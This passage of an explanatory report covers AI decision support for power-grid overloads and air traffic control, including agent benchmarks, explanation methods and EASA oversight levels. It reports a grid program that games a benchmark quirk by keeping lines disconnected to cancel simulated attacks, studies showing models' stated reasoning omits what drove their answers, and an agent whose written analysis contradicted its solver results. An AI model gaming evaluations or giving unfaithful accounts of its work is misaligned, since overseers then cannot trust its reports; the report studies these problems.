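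In *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, Mussi, Metelli and colleagues describe how staff deal with overloads today. Staff work out remedies by hand, largely from experience, and test them in a simulator. They can change how lines and substations are connected (switching), raise the output of some power stations and lower that of others (redispatch), use batteries or limit consumption. They can also order wind and solar farms to produce less than the weather allows (curtailment).

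Each remedy has a "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes to work. If a relay will disconnect the line at 14:20 and a gas plant needs 12 minutes to change its output, staff have to call the plant by 14:08. If switching takes one minute, they can start it as late as 14:19.

### An overloaded line and three remedies

Suppose a city consumes 720 megawatts (MW). A wind farm at North substation supplies 240 MW and a gas-fired station at West substation supplies 480 MW. One line runs from North to the city, two parallel circuits run from West to the city, and a tie line joins North and West. The North line can carry 300 MW and each West circuit 250 MW.

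Electricity divides among all the paths open to it. If the North line, the tie and the pair of West circuits have equal reactance (opposition to alternating current), two-thirds of each station's power takes the direct route and one-third goes round through the other substation. Ignoring losses, the North line carries

⅔ × 240 + ⅓ × 480 = 320 MW

which is 107 percent of its rating. Staff could open the tie, so that all of West's power goes straight to the city. They could also reduce output at West or North and make up the difference with a reserve plant in the city. Curtailing the wind farm relieves the line by two-thirds of a megawatt for each megawatt cut, compared with one-third at West, so 30 MW of curtailment does the work of 60 MW of redispatch.

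| Remedy | Load on North line | Load on each West circuit | Highest load if one West circuit then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 107% | 80% | 140% |
| Open the tie | 80% | 96% | 192% |
| Redispatch 60 MW from West to the city | 100% | 72% | 130% |
| Curtail 30 MW of wind, replaced in the city | 100% | 78% | 133% |

Opening the tie wastes no wind power and needs no extra fuel. Suppose an AI assistant recommends it.

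### How an assistant searches for remedies

A real network offers far more choices. A substation with ten connected elements and two busbars (the conductors that join the elements) has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible ways to assign the elements to the busbars, half of them mirror images of the other half. Staff can combine these with changes at other substations and with any amount of redispatch.

The Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competitions test whether software can operate a simulated grid. A program observes the grid every five minutes and chooses an action, trying to avoid a blackout for days or weeks. Researchers had already used a rule-based expert system to find switching remedies in 2018. Later approaches included reinforcement learning and look-ahead search like that of the game-playing program AlphaZero. The winning entry of 2023 led to an agent that combines switching, continuous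 adjustments and hand-written rules.

The 2026 edition belongs to AI4REALNET, a research project that the European Union and Switzerland fund. Its partners include grid, railway and air traffic operators. Krame Kadurha, van der Burg and colleagues (2026), in *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control*, describe an entry that works in stages. It first uses quick linear approximations, like the thirds in the example, and stored switching patterns to pick promising actions. It then simulates each one for ten minutes with a full power-flow calculation, which finds the voltages and flows throughout the network. Finally, it ranks the actions by a cost:

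*J* = Ψ + 0.05χ + 0.1Ω

Ψ measures the worst state the lines reach during the simulation. It rises with the square of any overload, so a line at 120 percent adds four times as much as one at 110 percent, and it falls slightly when lines have spare capacity. χ is the share of available renewable power that the action wastes. Ω measures redispatch, weighted by generator cost, and counts only when the grid was initially uncongested. Apart from emergency fallbacks, the program acts only if the best action is better than doing nothing.

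On a network of 118 buses (connection points) and 186 lines, the program completed 189 of 208 week-long scenarios in the final test. It made 99 percent of its decisions in under 0.77 seconds, which is fast enough for use in a control room.

The program's success depends partly on a quirk of the benchmark. The simulated attacker cancels an attack in a region if any of the lines it might target there is already out of service, so the program deliberately keeps one such line disconnected in each region. In tests on 764 scenarios, the program faced 62 attacks and completed 706 scenarios with this tactic, compared with 2,378 attacks and 679 completed scenarios without it. On a real grid, disconnecting these lines would not prevent lightning strikes and would only reduce spare capacity. Krame Kadurha and colleagues disclose this, but an operator that saw only the completion rate would not know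 about it unless it asked why the program had disconnected those lines.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) describes AI4REALNET's plans for an assistant that would anticipate events, learn from staff feedback and adapt how it interacts with them. A separate function would monitor the assistant's behaviour for anomalies. The interface would explain the assistant's output, let staff explore alternatives, prompt them to contribute their own judgement and show them patterns in their own decisions, including biases. The framework also draws on earlier work in which an assistant warns staff in advance when it has little confidence in its actions, so they have time to take over.

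### Explaining "open the tie"

An assistant could begin with a list of the inputs that most influenced its recommendation. Software can produce this list by varying each input slightly and checking whether the recommendation changes. For a recommendation to open a tie, the list might start with the load on the North line. Staff could check that the assistant used sensible, current data. If a sensor that technicians disconnected last week appeared near the top, staff would have good reason to reject the advice. But the list would not show whether opening the tie is safe.

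Such a list can also be somewhat arbitrary. In the example, the output of the two stations determines every flow, so a method could credit the wind farm, the tie or the North line for the same information. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, to imitate a neural network on a 14-bus grid. The two chose the same action in 78 percent of test cases, but the network relied mainly on line loads, while the tree relied mainly on which busbar each element was connected to. The list shows which inputs one model relied on, and another model can give the same advice using different ones.

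Staff often want to know what would happen if they took a different action. The table above gives this kind of explanation. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions, the first AI decision-support tool in a transmission operator's control room, takes this approach. It presents evidence for and against a range of options, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject, to reduce both blind reliance and blanket distrust.

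A comparison can mislead by leaving things out. The last column shows that, with the tie open, the failure of one West circuit would leave the other carrying nearly twice its rating. Without that column, opening the tie would look like the cheapest adequate remedy. Staff could close the tie again, but they would have to do so before the second circuit tripped. The list may also omit the best remedy, since any practical program searches only some of the possible actions.

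A simulated forecast also gives staff a prediction they can test. If the assistant predicts that the load on the North line will fall to 80 percent, they can run the same case in their own simulator before acting and check the prediction against the meters afterwards. But the forecast depends on its assumptions. With the tie open, all the wind power must flow through the North line, so if a gust raises the farm's output to 310 MW, the line will be overloaded again, at 103 percent.

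The simulator's model of the network can also be out of date. On the competition platform, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' code kept using linear approximations for the original layout after switching had changed it. Their forward simulations also leave out unannounced outages. A forecast that left out such outages would show the tie remedy working and omit the 192 percent.

The assistant could also explain in words that the tie is sending 80 MW of West's power down the overloaded line, and that opening the tie gives this power a direct route without changing any generator's output. Both statements are true, and a busy engineer would grasp them faster than a table. But the text omits the risk on the West circuits, and the assistant could write an equally persuasive paragraph for redispatch. Staff also cannot tell from the wording whether the 80 MW figure came from a power-flow calculation or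 from the language model's guess.

### Language-model agents with and without a solver

A language model can try to answer a question about the grid by itself, or it can call a power-flow solver, a conventional program that does the full calculation. Two 2026 papers compare these approaches directly. *VeraGrid-Agent* (Tripathi, Mohsenian-Rad and Raissi, 2026) tests seven models with multiple-choice questions about a small local network. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (Rojas, Albassam and colleagues, 2026) tests power-flow calculations and the repair of simulated faults.

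| Test | Grid and cases | Model without a solver | Model with a solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tripathi and colleagues, questions | 8 buses, 150 questions | 41–49% correct | 97–100% correct |
| Rojas and colleagues, line flows (GPT-5.5) | 14 buses, 40 cases | average error 3.1 MW | average error 0.003 MW |
| Rojas and colleagues, line flows (GPT-5.5) | 118 buses, 40 cases | average error 98.8 MW | average error 0.003 MW |
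| Rojas and colleagues, fault repair (GPT-4o) | 14, 30 and 57 buses, 39 cases | 3 repaired | 17 repaired |

Random guessing would get a quarter of the multiple-choice questions right, so the models did only moderately better than chance without the solver. With it, the seven models made eight errors in 1,050 answers. In one case, the model never called the solver. In the other seven cases, the solver ran correctly but the model still gave a wrong answer, for example by adding up losses from only one end of each line.

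The repair test is harder and closer to control-room work. The agent could try an action, recalculate the flows and try again, whereas the model without a solver proposed only one repair. The comparison therefore measures the combined benefit of the solver and repeated attempts. Even with both, the agent's success fell from 8 of 13 cases on the smallest grid to 3 of 13 on the largest, which is still far smaller than a national network. The agent used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and newer models may do better.

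A solver's results are also no use if the agent gives it the wrong problem. In *Agentic Artificial Intelligence for Power Systems*, Tsybina, Konjicija and Peles (2026) built an agent from common design elements and tested it on planning tasks at six levels of difficulty. It solved only the two easiest levels, on grids of 100 and 1,000 buses. It succeeded in all 40 attempts at these levels with GPT-5.4 and in 30 of 40 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. In the ten failures, the agent left out part of the electrical load it was supposed to test. It detected the mistake and sent a corrected request, but the software treated this as a repeat and returned the old results.

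At the third level, the agent had to test what would happen if single pieces of equipment near a new load failed. With GPT-5.4, it used up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) without sending any failure cases to the solver. Inefficient supporting code, not the language model, caused the simplest tasks to fail on grids of 10,000 and 100,000 buses. The developers have since fixed the problem for 10,000 buses.

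Searching for dangerous combinations of failures tests how well an agent chooses what to calculate. *PowerAgentBench-SS* (Mylonas, Foti and colleagues, 2026) used eight versions of a 39-bus grid, each with 1,035 possible pairs of line outages. An agent could check 80 pairs and had to report the 20 worst. GPT-5.5 found 30 percent of the worst 20 on average, compared with 8 percent for random choice and 52 percent for a simple script that checked the pairs with the most heavily loaded lines. None of the four language models tried to reduce the danger, although they had a tool for it. The test used a simplified calculation without voltage limits, so it gives little evidence of how the agents would handle voltage problems.

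Earlier results looked better. *GridMind* (2025) reports that every tested model succeeded on a 118-bus case when it could call a solver. Tsybina and colleagues object that the underlying test grids have practically unlimited transmission and generating capacity, which makes them much easier than a congested network. *Grid-Agent* (2025) reports that four models resolved every case of exceeded limits, while the small GPT-4.1-nano had a low success rate. Grid-Agent also has more safeguards than most systems. It tries each remedy in an isolated environment, has a second agent validate it and can undo it, according to *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026). Another system, GAIA, only advises and leaves decisions to human dispatchers.

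Agents that can write their own calculations can solve small grid problems without a ready-made solver. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (Trashchenkov, 2026) tested three coding agents on 41 compact engineering tasks, such as calculating fault currents and scheduling a battery. The agent running GPT-5.5 found workable solutions to 40 of the published tasks and all 41 newly generated ones. A model's poor arithmetic in a single reply is therefore weak evidence of what it can do with a computer. However, the tasks involve a few buses at most, and Trashchenkov does not present them as a test of industrial work.

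RTE, the French transmission operator, is starting with grid studies rather than live control. *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers* (Picault and Goubet, 2026) describes an interface that lets agents run RTE's simulation software. An expert approves the plan and reviews the results, and the interface can export the study as a script for others to rerun. RTE has tried it on benchmark grids and on its own full-size networks, but only in preliminary tests without published success rates.

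### Stated reasoning as evidence

Many language models write out reasoning before they answer. This reasoning may not show why the model chose one remedy over another, even when every number in it comes from a solver. Researchers call reasoning *faithful* if it reflects what drove the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' stated reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 percent. Explanations that omitted the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a detailed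 explanation can still leave out what influenced the answer.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints, though less often. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin and colleagues asked models whether one thing was larger than another, then reversed the question. Models sometimes answered yes to both and wrote a plausible argument for each answer. The rate of these contradictions ranged from 13 percent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning.

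The evaluation group METR took a more favourable view in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). It repeated the hint experiment with clues that models could use only by working through several steps, and the models' written reasoning almost always revealed the clue. Written reasoning may therefore be more informative about a long study of possible outages than about a quick choice between two remedies. None of these experiments involved power grids, and the models tested are more than a year old.

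The grid experiments show a more basic problem, which is that an agent's account can be wrong even when the model has the correct results. Tsybina and colleagues found that when their agent went beyond its task to pick the cheapest solution or make recommendations, its analysis did not match the solver's numbers with either model. This mismatch does not show what drove the agent's choices.

An operator therefore cannot use the agent's stated reasoning as the audit record. Suppose a shift note says that staff usually open the tie on windy days, and the agent follows the note but justifies its advice only by power flows. An investigator who has only that reasoning will not learn that the note mattered. With all the inputs, the investigator can remove the note, run the case several times and see whether the recommendation changes.

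The operator should still keep the agent's reasoning, because it may reveal a misunderstanding or suggest where to look. If the agent writes that it simulated curtailment and rejected it, the operator can check the record of tool requests to see whether it ran that simulation. Mylonas and colleagues score agents similarly, giving full credit for a dangerous outage only if the agent both reported it and checked it with the approved tool. Trashchenkov leaves explanations out of the score, because fluent text can hide a physical error. A later section covers what these records should contain and who should control them.

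### Readable models or checked outputs

One response to unreliable explanations is to use a model that people can read directly. Dmitruka and Freivalds's decision tree has 100 possible outcomes, and its upper branches simply test which busbar an element is connected to. An engineer can trace any recommendation through at most 18 tests. The tree also outperformed the neural network it imitated, keeping the simulated grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 episodes, compared with 37 for the network.

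The neural network was a weak baseline, however, because Dmitruka and Freivalds trained it only briefly, and they acknowledge that it was probably not at its best. In one episode, the tree also pushed a line above 120 percent of its rating. An engineer could read the rule that led to this and still not foresee the overload, because the rule does not include the physics of the grid. Dmitruka and Freivalds recommend strict limits on the tree's actions, checks for possible outages and a fallback to conservative operation, which is much the same protection that an opaque model needs.

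The alternative is to let an opaque system propose actions and have an independent program check them. Rojas and colleagues propose reporting a number only if a trusted tool produced it and it passed an explicit check against physical and operating limits. Tests by Krame Kadurha and colleagues show that checking can make a weak optimiser useful. Acting alone, an existing optimiser completed only 70 of 764 scenarios, fewer than the 152 completed by doing nothing. When a larger program simulated the optimiser's proposals before using them, the program completed 706 scenarios, compared with 631 without the optimiser.

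Such a check is only as reliable as its model of the grid, and its code can contain mistakes. In one of Trashchenkov's tasks, three agents correctly identified a faulty section of line, but a programming error caused the scoring program to mark them all wrong. The benchmark's self-test did not catch the error because the reference answer came from the same code. Where possible, an operator should therefore use a checking program that shares neither code nor network data with the assistant. If both rely on the same outdated map of the grid, they could approve the same bad action.

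For an overloaded line, the case for checking outputs is the stronger one. A solver can test a remedy in seconds, including what would happen if another line failed, and the result doesn't depend on why the assistant proposed it. In the example, this check would show that opening the tie is dangerous, however convincing the explanation was. It would not settle whether to waste wind power or burn more gas, so staff also need to see the alternatives and their costs.

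CISA and its partners left open whether explanation tools are good enough for OT, and the answer may therefore differ from tool to tool. Staff can test a forecast or a comparison of remedies against an independent calculation, but they have no comparable test for a ranking of inputs or a written rationale while the line is heating up. They also have no solver to check the generator-failure model in the previous section, because nobody can calculate whether a bearing will fail within 30 days. The case for a readable model is stronger there, because its rules may be the only thing an engineer can examine before the outcome is known.

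## Air traffic control: how controllers respond to automated advice

Many plans for AI in infrastructure assume that a person who sees an explanation can supervise the machine. Air traffic control is a good place to test this because researchers have given professional controllers automated advice in simulators and recorded how they responded.

Controllers still decide for themselves how to resolve conflicts between aircraft. Their tools predict flight paths and flag possible conflicts but do not suggest what to do, according to Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*. The system closest to automating these decisions is ARGOS, a prototype from the European agency Eurocontrol that uses hand-written rules and is not yet in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration has launched an $875 million programme that uses AI to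 make US airspace more efficient. Critics say it will not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, as Rose (2026) reports in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace*.

### What a controller does, and in what time

An en-route controller is responsible for a sector, a block of airspace that aircraft cross between airports. The controller watches the radar, predicts which aircraft will come too close to each other, and radios pilots to turn, climb or descend. The controller then checks that the pilots comply, and hands each aircraft to the next sector at an agreed height. In the basic course at NATS, the UK's main air traffic service, trainees must keep aircraft at least 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically.

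Suppose two airliners fly straight at each other at the same height, each at 450 knots. The gap closes at 900 knots, or 15 nautical miles a minute. If the controller turns one of them by an angle θ when they are a distance *D* apart, they will pass each other at a distance of

*D* × sin(θ/2)

ignoring the time the turn takes. A gentle 15-degree turn keeps them 5 miles apart only if it starts when they are at least 38 miles apart, about two and a half minutes before they would meet. A 30-degree turn can wait until 19 miles, or 77 seconds.

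In one simulator used in the experiments below, aircraft symbols turned amber 60 seconds before a loss of separation and red, with an audible alarm, at 30 seconds. At the amber warning, the two airliners would be 20 miles apart. A controller who relied on a 30-degree turn would have less than three seconds to choose it, radio the pilot and see the aircraft respond. Controllers therefore work minutes ahead of such warnings, and advice has to reach them just as early.

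NATS also teaches a stricter standard than the minimum distances. Trainees learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if no further instructions follow. For example, a controller might clear an aircraft to climb only to 1,000 feet below a crossing flight, then allow it to go higher once the other has passed. If the radio fails before the second instruction, the two aircraft are still safely separated.

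### Advice in the controller's own style

In *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013) tested whether controllers respond better to advice that resembles their own work. They call this match "strategic conformance". Sixteen professional controllers first solved conflicts by hand. Later they received advice on disguised versions of the same conflicts. Some advice replayed the controller's earlier solution, and some did not match it. Controllers accepted the matching advice more often, agreed with it more and answered it faster.

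When automated advice replayed controllers' own solutions, they rejected it in 61 of 256 cases (23.8 percent), according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2* project page.

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn examined why controllers reject automated advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees, solved the same two-aircraft conflict four times among other traffic. Ten kept some part of their solution the same all four times, such as always moving the same aircraft or always turning one to the right. But only three always turned the same aircraft to the right. Controllers may therefore reject some advice because they would have solved the conflict differently that day.

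The follow-up also tested for bias against machines by telling five experienced controllers that the advice came either from a colleague or from automation. They preferred the human source in questionnaires, but matching had a small effect in the simulations, and five people are too few for a firm conclusion. *Automation transparency and personalized decision support* (2016) reports on nine trainees, apparently the same group. They accepted matching advice more often than other advice, by about as much as in earlier studies, but the difference was not statistically significant.

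### MAHALO: matching and transparency together

MAHALO, a later EU-funded project, varied both the style of the advice and the amount of explanation. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers and analysed data from 32, 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The Italian controllers averaged 21 years of experience and the Swedish controllers 16.5.

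Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the controller supervised an automated agent that handled routine traffic and proposed a turn whenever two aircraft were in conflict. The proposal came from a personal model of that controller, a model of the whole group, or a reinforcement-learning model that ignored controllers' preferences and minimised detours. The screen showed the proposed heading alone, the heading with a diagram of safe and unsafe headings, or the heading with both the diagram and a text explanation. Each controller worked through all nine combinations of model and display in two traffic scenarios.

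The researchers publish test statistics rather than acceptance percentages or standardised effect sizes. For the ratings of agreement, their *F* statistics can be converted into partial eta squared:

η² = (*F* × *d*₁) / (*F* × *d*₁ + *d*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the test's degrees of freedom. The result is the share of variation in the ratings that the type of advice accounts for, after setting aside the other sources of variation in the experiment. Researchers often treat 0.14 as large, although small samples tend to exaggerate it.

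| Group and scenario | Advice that controllers agreed with most | Effect of advice type (partial η²) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | Optimised | 0.34 |
| Italy, B | No significant overall difference | not reported |
| Sweden, A | Personal and optimised | 0.53 |
| Sweden, B | Personal and group | 0.61 |

The type of advice mattered a good deal, but controllers did not always favour personal advice. In Italy's scenario A, they changed the planned separation by an average of 0.54 nautical miles when the advice was optimised and 1.62 miles when it was supposedly personal. In Sweden's scenario A, the pattern was reversed, with average changes of 2.02 miles for optimised advice and 0.70 for personal advice. This was partly because the personal models were weak. Six solutions per scenario were too few to train them, so the researchers built them from whatever patterns they could find in each controller's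 choices. The optimised advice also differed between the countries, with a target separation of about 7 miles in Italy and more than 10 in Sweden.

More explanation had no significant overall effect on whether controllers accepted the advice. If anything, they seemed to accept it less. In Italy's scenario B, agreement with group advice rose as the display became more detailed, while agreement with personal and optimised advice fell.

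Westin and colleagues suggest that the details let controllers see the separation planned in the advice and compare it with their own preference. With the fullest explanation in that scenario, controllers whose usual margin was close to the optimised advice typically left the planned separation unchanged, while those with a different usual margin changed it by a median of 2.57 miles. The researchers split the controllers into small groups for this comparison, so their account is plausible but not firmly established. Still, it suggests that lower acceptance can mean an explanation is working, because these controllers had understood the advice well enough to disagree with it.

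### What acceptance rates leave out

An operator that judges an advisory tool by how often controllers accept its advice may choose the more dangerous way of using it. Suppose a tool gives 1,000 pieces of advice, of which 50 are wrong. One group of controllers accepts 90 percent of the correct advice and 80 percent of the wrong advice. A second group accepts 75 percent of the correct advice and 20 percent of the wrong advice. The first group accepts 89.5 percent of all the advice, including 40 wrong pieces. The second accepts about 72 percent, including 10 wrong pieces.

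The conformance experiments cannot show which group real controllers resemble. In the follow-up study, the researchers told participants that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, so rejecting it was a matter of preference. Supervisors have the harder job of catching a rare bad instruction among many good ones, and research outside air traffic control gives reason to doubt that people do this well.

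*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on automated advice instead of checking for oneself. In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, in which students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some had a reliable but imperfect aid that announced events. They responded to 59 percent of the events the aid missed, while students without an aid responded to 97 percent of the same events. Students also followed wrong instructions from the aid when accurate gauges contradicted them. Trained controllers might do better, but the students missed events even though the gauges were in plain view.

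Attention also fades when little happens. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand for an occasional double jump. They missed about 15 percent of the jumps in the first half-hour and more than 25 percent in the second. A controller who handles traffic is kept busy, unlike Mackworth's observers, but handing that work to a reliable agent would make the controller's job more like theirs.

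Skills can also fade without practice. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent before its introduction and 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres may have contributed. Some skills fade more than others. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found their hand-flying mostly intact, but the pilots had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. A controller's main skill, predicting where aircraft will be in five minutes, is closer to those tasks than to hand-flying.

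### Do explanations help people catch wrong advice?

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues had people judge product reviews and answer law-school entrance questions with help from an AI of similar ability. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. With explanations, people working with the AI were no more accurate than when they saw only its answer and its confidence.

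Vasconcelos and colleagues reached a more hopeful result in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). In five experiments, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced the number of wrong answers that people accepted when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's route easy to check, but did not help when checking the explanation took as much effort as solving the maze.

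The two results are consistent if explanations help mainly by making advice easier to check. For the same reason, testable forecasts were preferable to written rationales in the grid control room. A controller can check a line on the radar that shows where two aircraft will pass and how far apart, much as a reader can trace a highlighted route through a maze. A text saying that the turn is efficient and respects aircraft performance gives the controller little to check. Neither experiment used controllers or had anyone's safety at stake, so the results can help designers choose a display to test but are not enough to predict how many errors it would catch.

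### Project Bluebird: agents in a trainee's exam

An operator might rely less on supervision if it had strong evidence that the agent itself controls traffic safely. Project Bluebird, a partnership between NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, is trying to gather such evidence by giving AI agents the exam that NATS sets for human trainees.

The trainees' basic course lasts five months and includes about 30 simulator exercises in a fictional sector called Medway. It follows requirements from the UK's aviation regulator. Instructors grade six areas: safety, controlling, planning, coordination with neighbouring sectors, communication and human factors. Carvell and colleagues adapted the course for software agents through workshops with controllers and instructors. They kept the first four areas but left out communication and human factors, since the agents send instructions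 as data and do not speak to pilots.

For the exam, an agent runs three half-hour exercises that its developers have not seen. An instructor watches each one, grades each area on a four-point scale and explains the grades in a report. A separate assessor then reads all three reports and marks each area satisfactory or unsatisfactory. To pass, the agent needs a satisfactory mark in every area.

Carvell and colleagues tested two prototypes, neither of them a language model. Hawk follows a decision tree that developers wrote after interviewing controllers. Falcon repeatedly adjusts the planned route of every aircraft in search of a safe and efficient combination.

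| Agent and test date | Areas marked satisfactory | Areas marked unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon, January 2025 | Coordination | Safety, controlling, planning |
| Hawk, January 2025 | None | All four |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Controlling, planning, coordination | Safety |

Neither agent has passed, but the written reports were useful. In January the assessor noted that Hawk's short-term plans did not always account for the wider situation. Its developers changed it to detect conflicts earlier and position aircraft in advance, and by August its planning was satisfactory.

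The instructors marked both agents down on safety because a late response from a pilot or a change in the wind could have brought aircraft too close together. A simple count of near misses would have made both agents look safe. Falcon's aircraft never came closer than the minimum distances, but in several situations Falcon had not ensured that they would stay apart. The comments on Hawk record no loss of separation, but they list one unsafe instruction and six failures to ensure separation.

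Human grading adds some uncertainty. At least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees or agents. The average rank correlation between their scores was 0.59, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Carvell and colleagues found that instructors scored agents no less consistently than trainees, which supports using the exam for both, but a borderline grade could still depend on the instructor.

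Even a pass would establish fairly little about live traffic. If an agent completes *T* hours without a loss of separation, and such losses occur at random at a constant rate, the highest rate consistent with the result at 95 percent confidence is about

3 / *T*

Three half-hour exercises give *T* = 1.5, so a perfect record would still be consistent with two losses an hour. Showing that there is fewer than one loss per 10,000 hours would take about 30,000 hours without a loss. For human trainees, the exam is an early step, and NATS trains them further before they work as licensed controllers. Examiners can assume that a trainee who handles a crossing conflict well in Medway understands crossing conflicts in general. They have less reason to assume this about software, which may fail on a slightly different arrangement of aircraft.

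The exercises also omit much of the job. The agreed exit heights are fixed in advance, the developers can switch off the wind, and the agent never deals with a pilot who mishears an instruction. The team has since tried an agent on historical traffic in a sector above London, between 20,000 and 30,000 feet, while controllers commented on its work. According to Aerospace America, the Turing Institute called the results "promising".

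The project also plans a live shadow trial of a sector, which *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes as the world's first. In a shadow trial, the agent receives live data but its instructions do not reach the aircraft. No results appear to have been published by early December 2026. Such a trial would test the agent on real traffic only until its instructions differed from the controller's, after which the team would have to rely on simulation again.

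### Levels of authority in European aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how much authority they take from people. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) lists four levels, from background analysis at Level 0 to advanced automation at Level 3. Its 2024 concept paper splits each of the upper three levels into sublevels.

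| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Improves the information on screen | Decides and acts |
| 1B | Helps choose a decision or action | Decides and acts |
| 2A | Acts to help the person reach their own goal | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
| 2B | Works with the person towards a shared goal | Oversees everything and can override at any time |
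| 3A | Decides and acts with full authority | Monitors remotely as a safeguard |
| 3B | Decides and acts with full authority | Has no part in the operation |

EASA lists a conflict detector that analyses climb profiles as an example of Level 1A. By EASA's definitions, MAHALO's proposed turns would be Level 1B, and its automatic handling of routine traffic would be Level 2. Hawk would be Level 2 if a controller could override every instruction, and Level 3 if it ran a sector alone.

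At Level 2 the system may choose and carry out actions, but the person remains accountable for the operation. This is reasonable only if the person can oversee those actions, and the experiments above suggest that a display and an override button do not guarantee that they can. EASA seems to agree. In its September paper, it says that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and it tells authorities to ask whether the human role is realistic in abnormal conditions as well as normal ones.

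EASA defines explainability by audience. Engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need detail about how a model works, which the 2024 paper calls development and post-operations explainability. Controllers and pilots need operational explainability, which EASA asks for from Level 1B upwards. EASA would assess whether these explanations are understandable, relevant, valid, timely and at the right level of detail. It also notes that a good explanation can lower trust, for example by warning that the system has malfunctioned. MAHALO's controllers became readier to alter advice once they saw its target, which would not count as a failure by this standard.

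The 2024 paper recommends that developers provide a way to record, for investigators, the sequence of inputs and outputs and the system's interactions with staff. The record may include voice communications or images of a controller's actions at the workstation. Recording should start automatically, before or when the system begins to operate.

Under its 2024 guidance, EASA will initially accept systems trained on labelled examples only if they fall outside the two most critical software levels for air traffic management. The paper also notes that rules for large aircraft require a flight deck that helps crews avoid and manage errors, but the equivalent European rules for air traffic management contain no such requirement for equipment design.

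Most of this is still guidance or proposal. In November 2025 EASA responded to the EU's AI Act by proposing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. A later section covers the Act's legal duties of oversight. A second proposal will connect the specifications to existing aviation rules, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. In June 2026 EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and Level 3, and took comments until 12 August.

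For Level 3, the draft describes "remote oversight", in which a person intervenes when the system raises an alert, and "delegated oversight", in which a separate system does the monitoring. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a personal essay on the draft, summarises both. Remote oversight avoids hours of watching a screen, but it relies on the system to detect its own problems. Students in Skitka's study missed about four in ten events when the aid did not alert them.

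### Time, information, skill and the power to refuse

A controller can supervise an automated adviser only if the advice arrives early enough to check. In the head-on example, a 15-degree turn has to begin by the time the aircraft are 38 miles apart. If the advice appears at 60 miles, the controller has about 87 seconds to check it, think of an alternative, radio the pilot and wait for the turn. At 45 miles the controller has 27 seconds, and most controllers would have to accept the advice or use a sharper manoeuvre. An operator can measure this margin in a simulator for each type of conflict, and let the tool advise only where the margin is long enough.

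The controller also needs information that can expose a mistake, such as the expected passing distance, which the controller can compare with the radar. As with the grid checks, this works only if the adviser and the radar display do not share the same faulty data. CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in MAHALO were reluctant to accept every solution without inspecting it first. An operator would benefit from protecting that habit, even though it slows the tool down.

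To maintain their skills, controllers need regular practice at both predicting and handling conflicts without the tool. They also need to be tested, which an instructor can do by inserting wrong advice into simulator sessions and counting how often controllers catch it. The acceptance experiments did not do this. The errors should be plausible, such as a turn that solves one conflict but creates another three minutes later, because controllers will easily spot a turn straight into another aircraft's path.

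Whether controllers can refuse automated advice depends partly on the interface. In MAHALO's Italian simulations, controllers could alter a proposed turn or replace it with a change of altitude, but they had no reject button and could not choose to move the other aircraft instead. The Swedish version added both options. Staffing can also limit controllers' ability to refuse, though less visibly. If an operator uses the automated adviser to give each controller twice as many aircraft as one person can handle unaided, controllers may be able to refuse a few pieces of advice but cannot switch the adviser off. The operator therefore has to cap traffic at a level controllers can manage alone, or be able to reduce it quickly enough when they reject the advice.

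## Autonomous cooling of data centres: limits built into the controller

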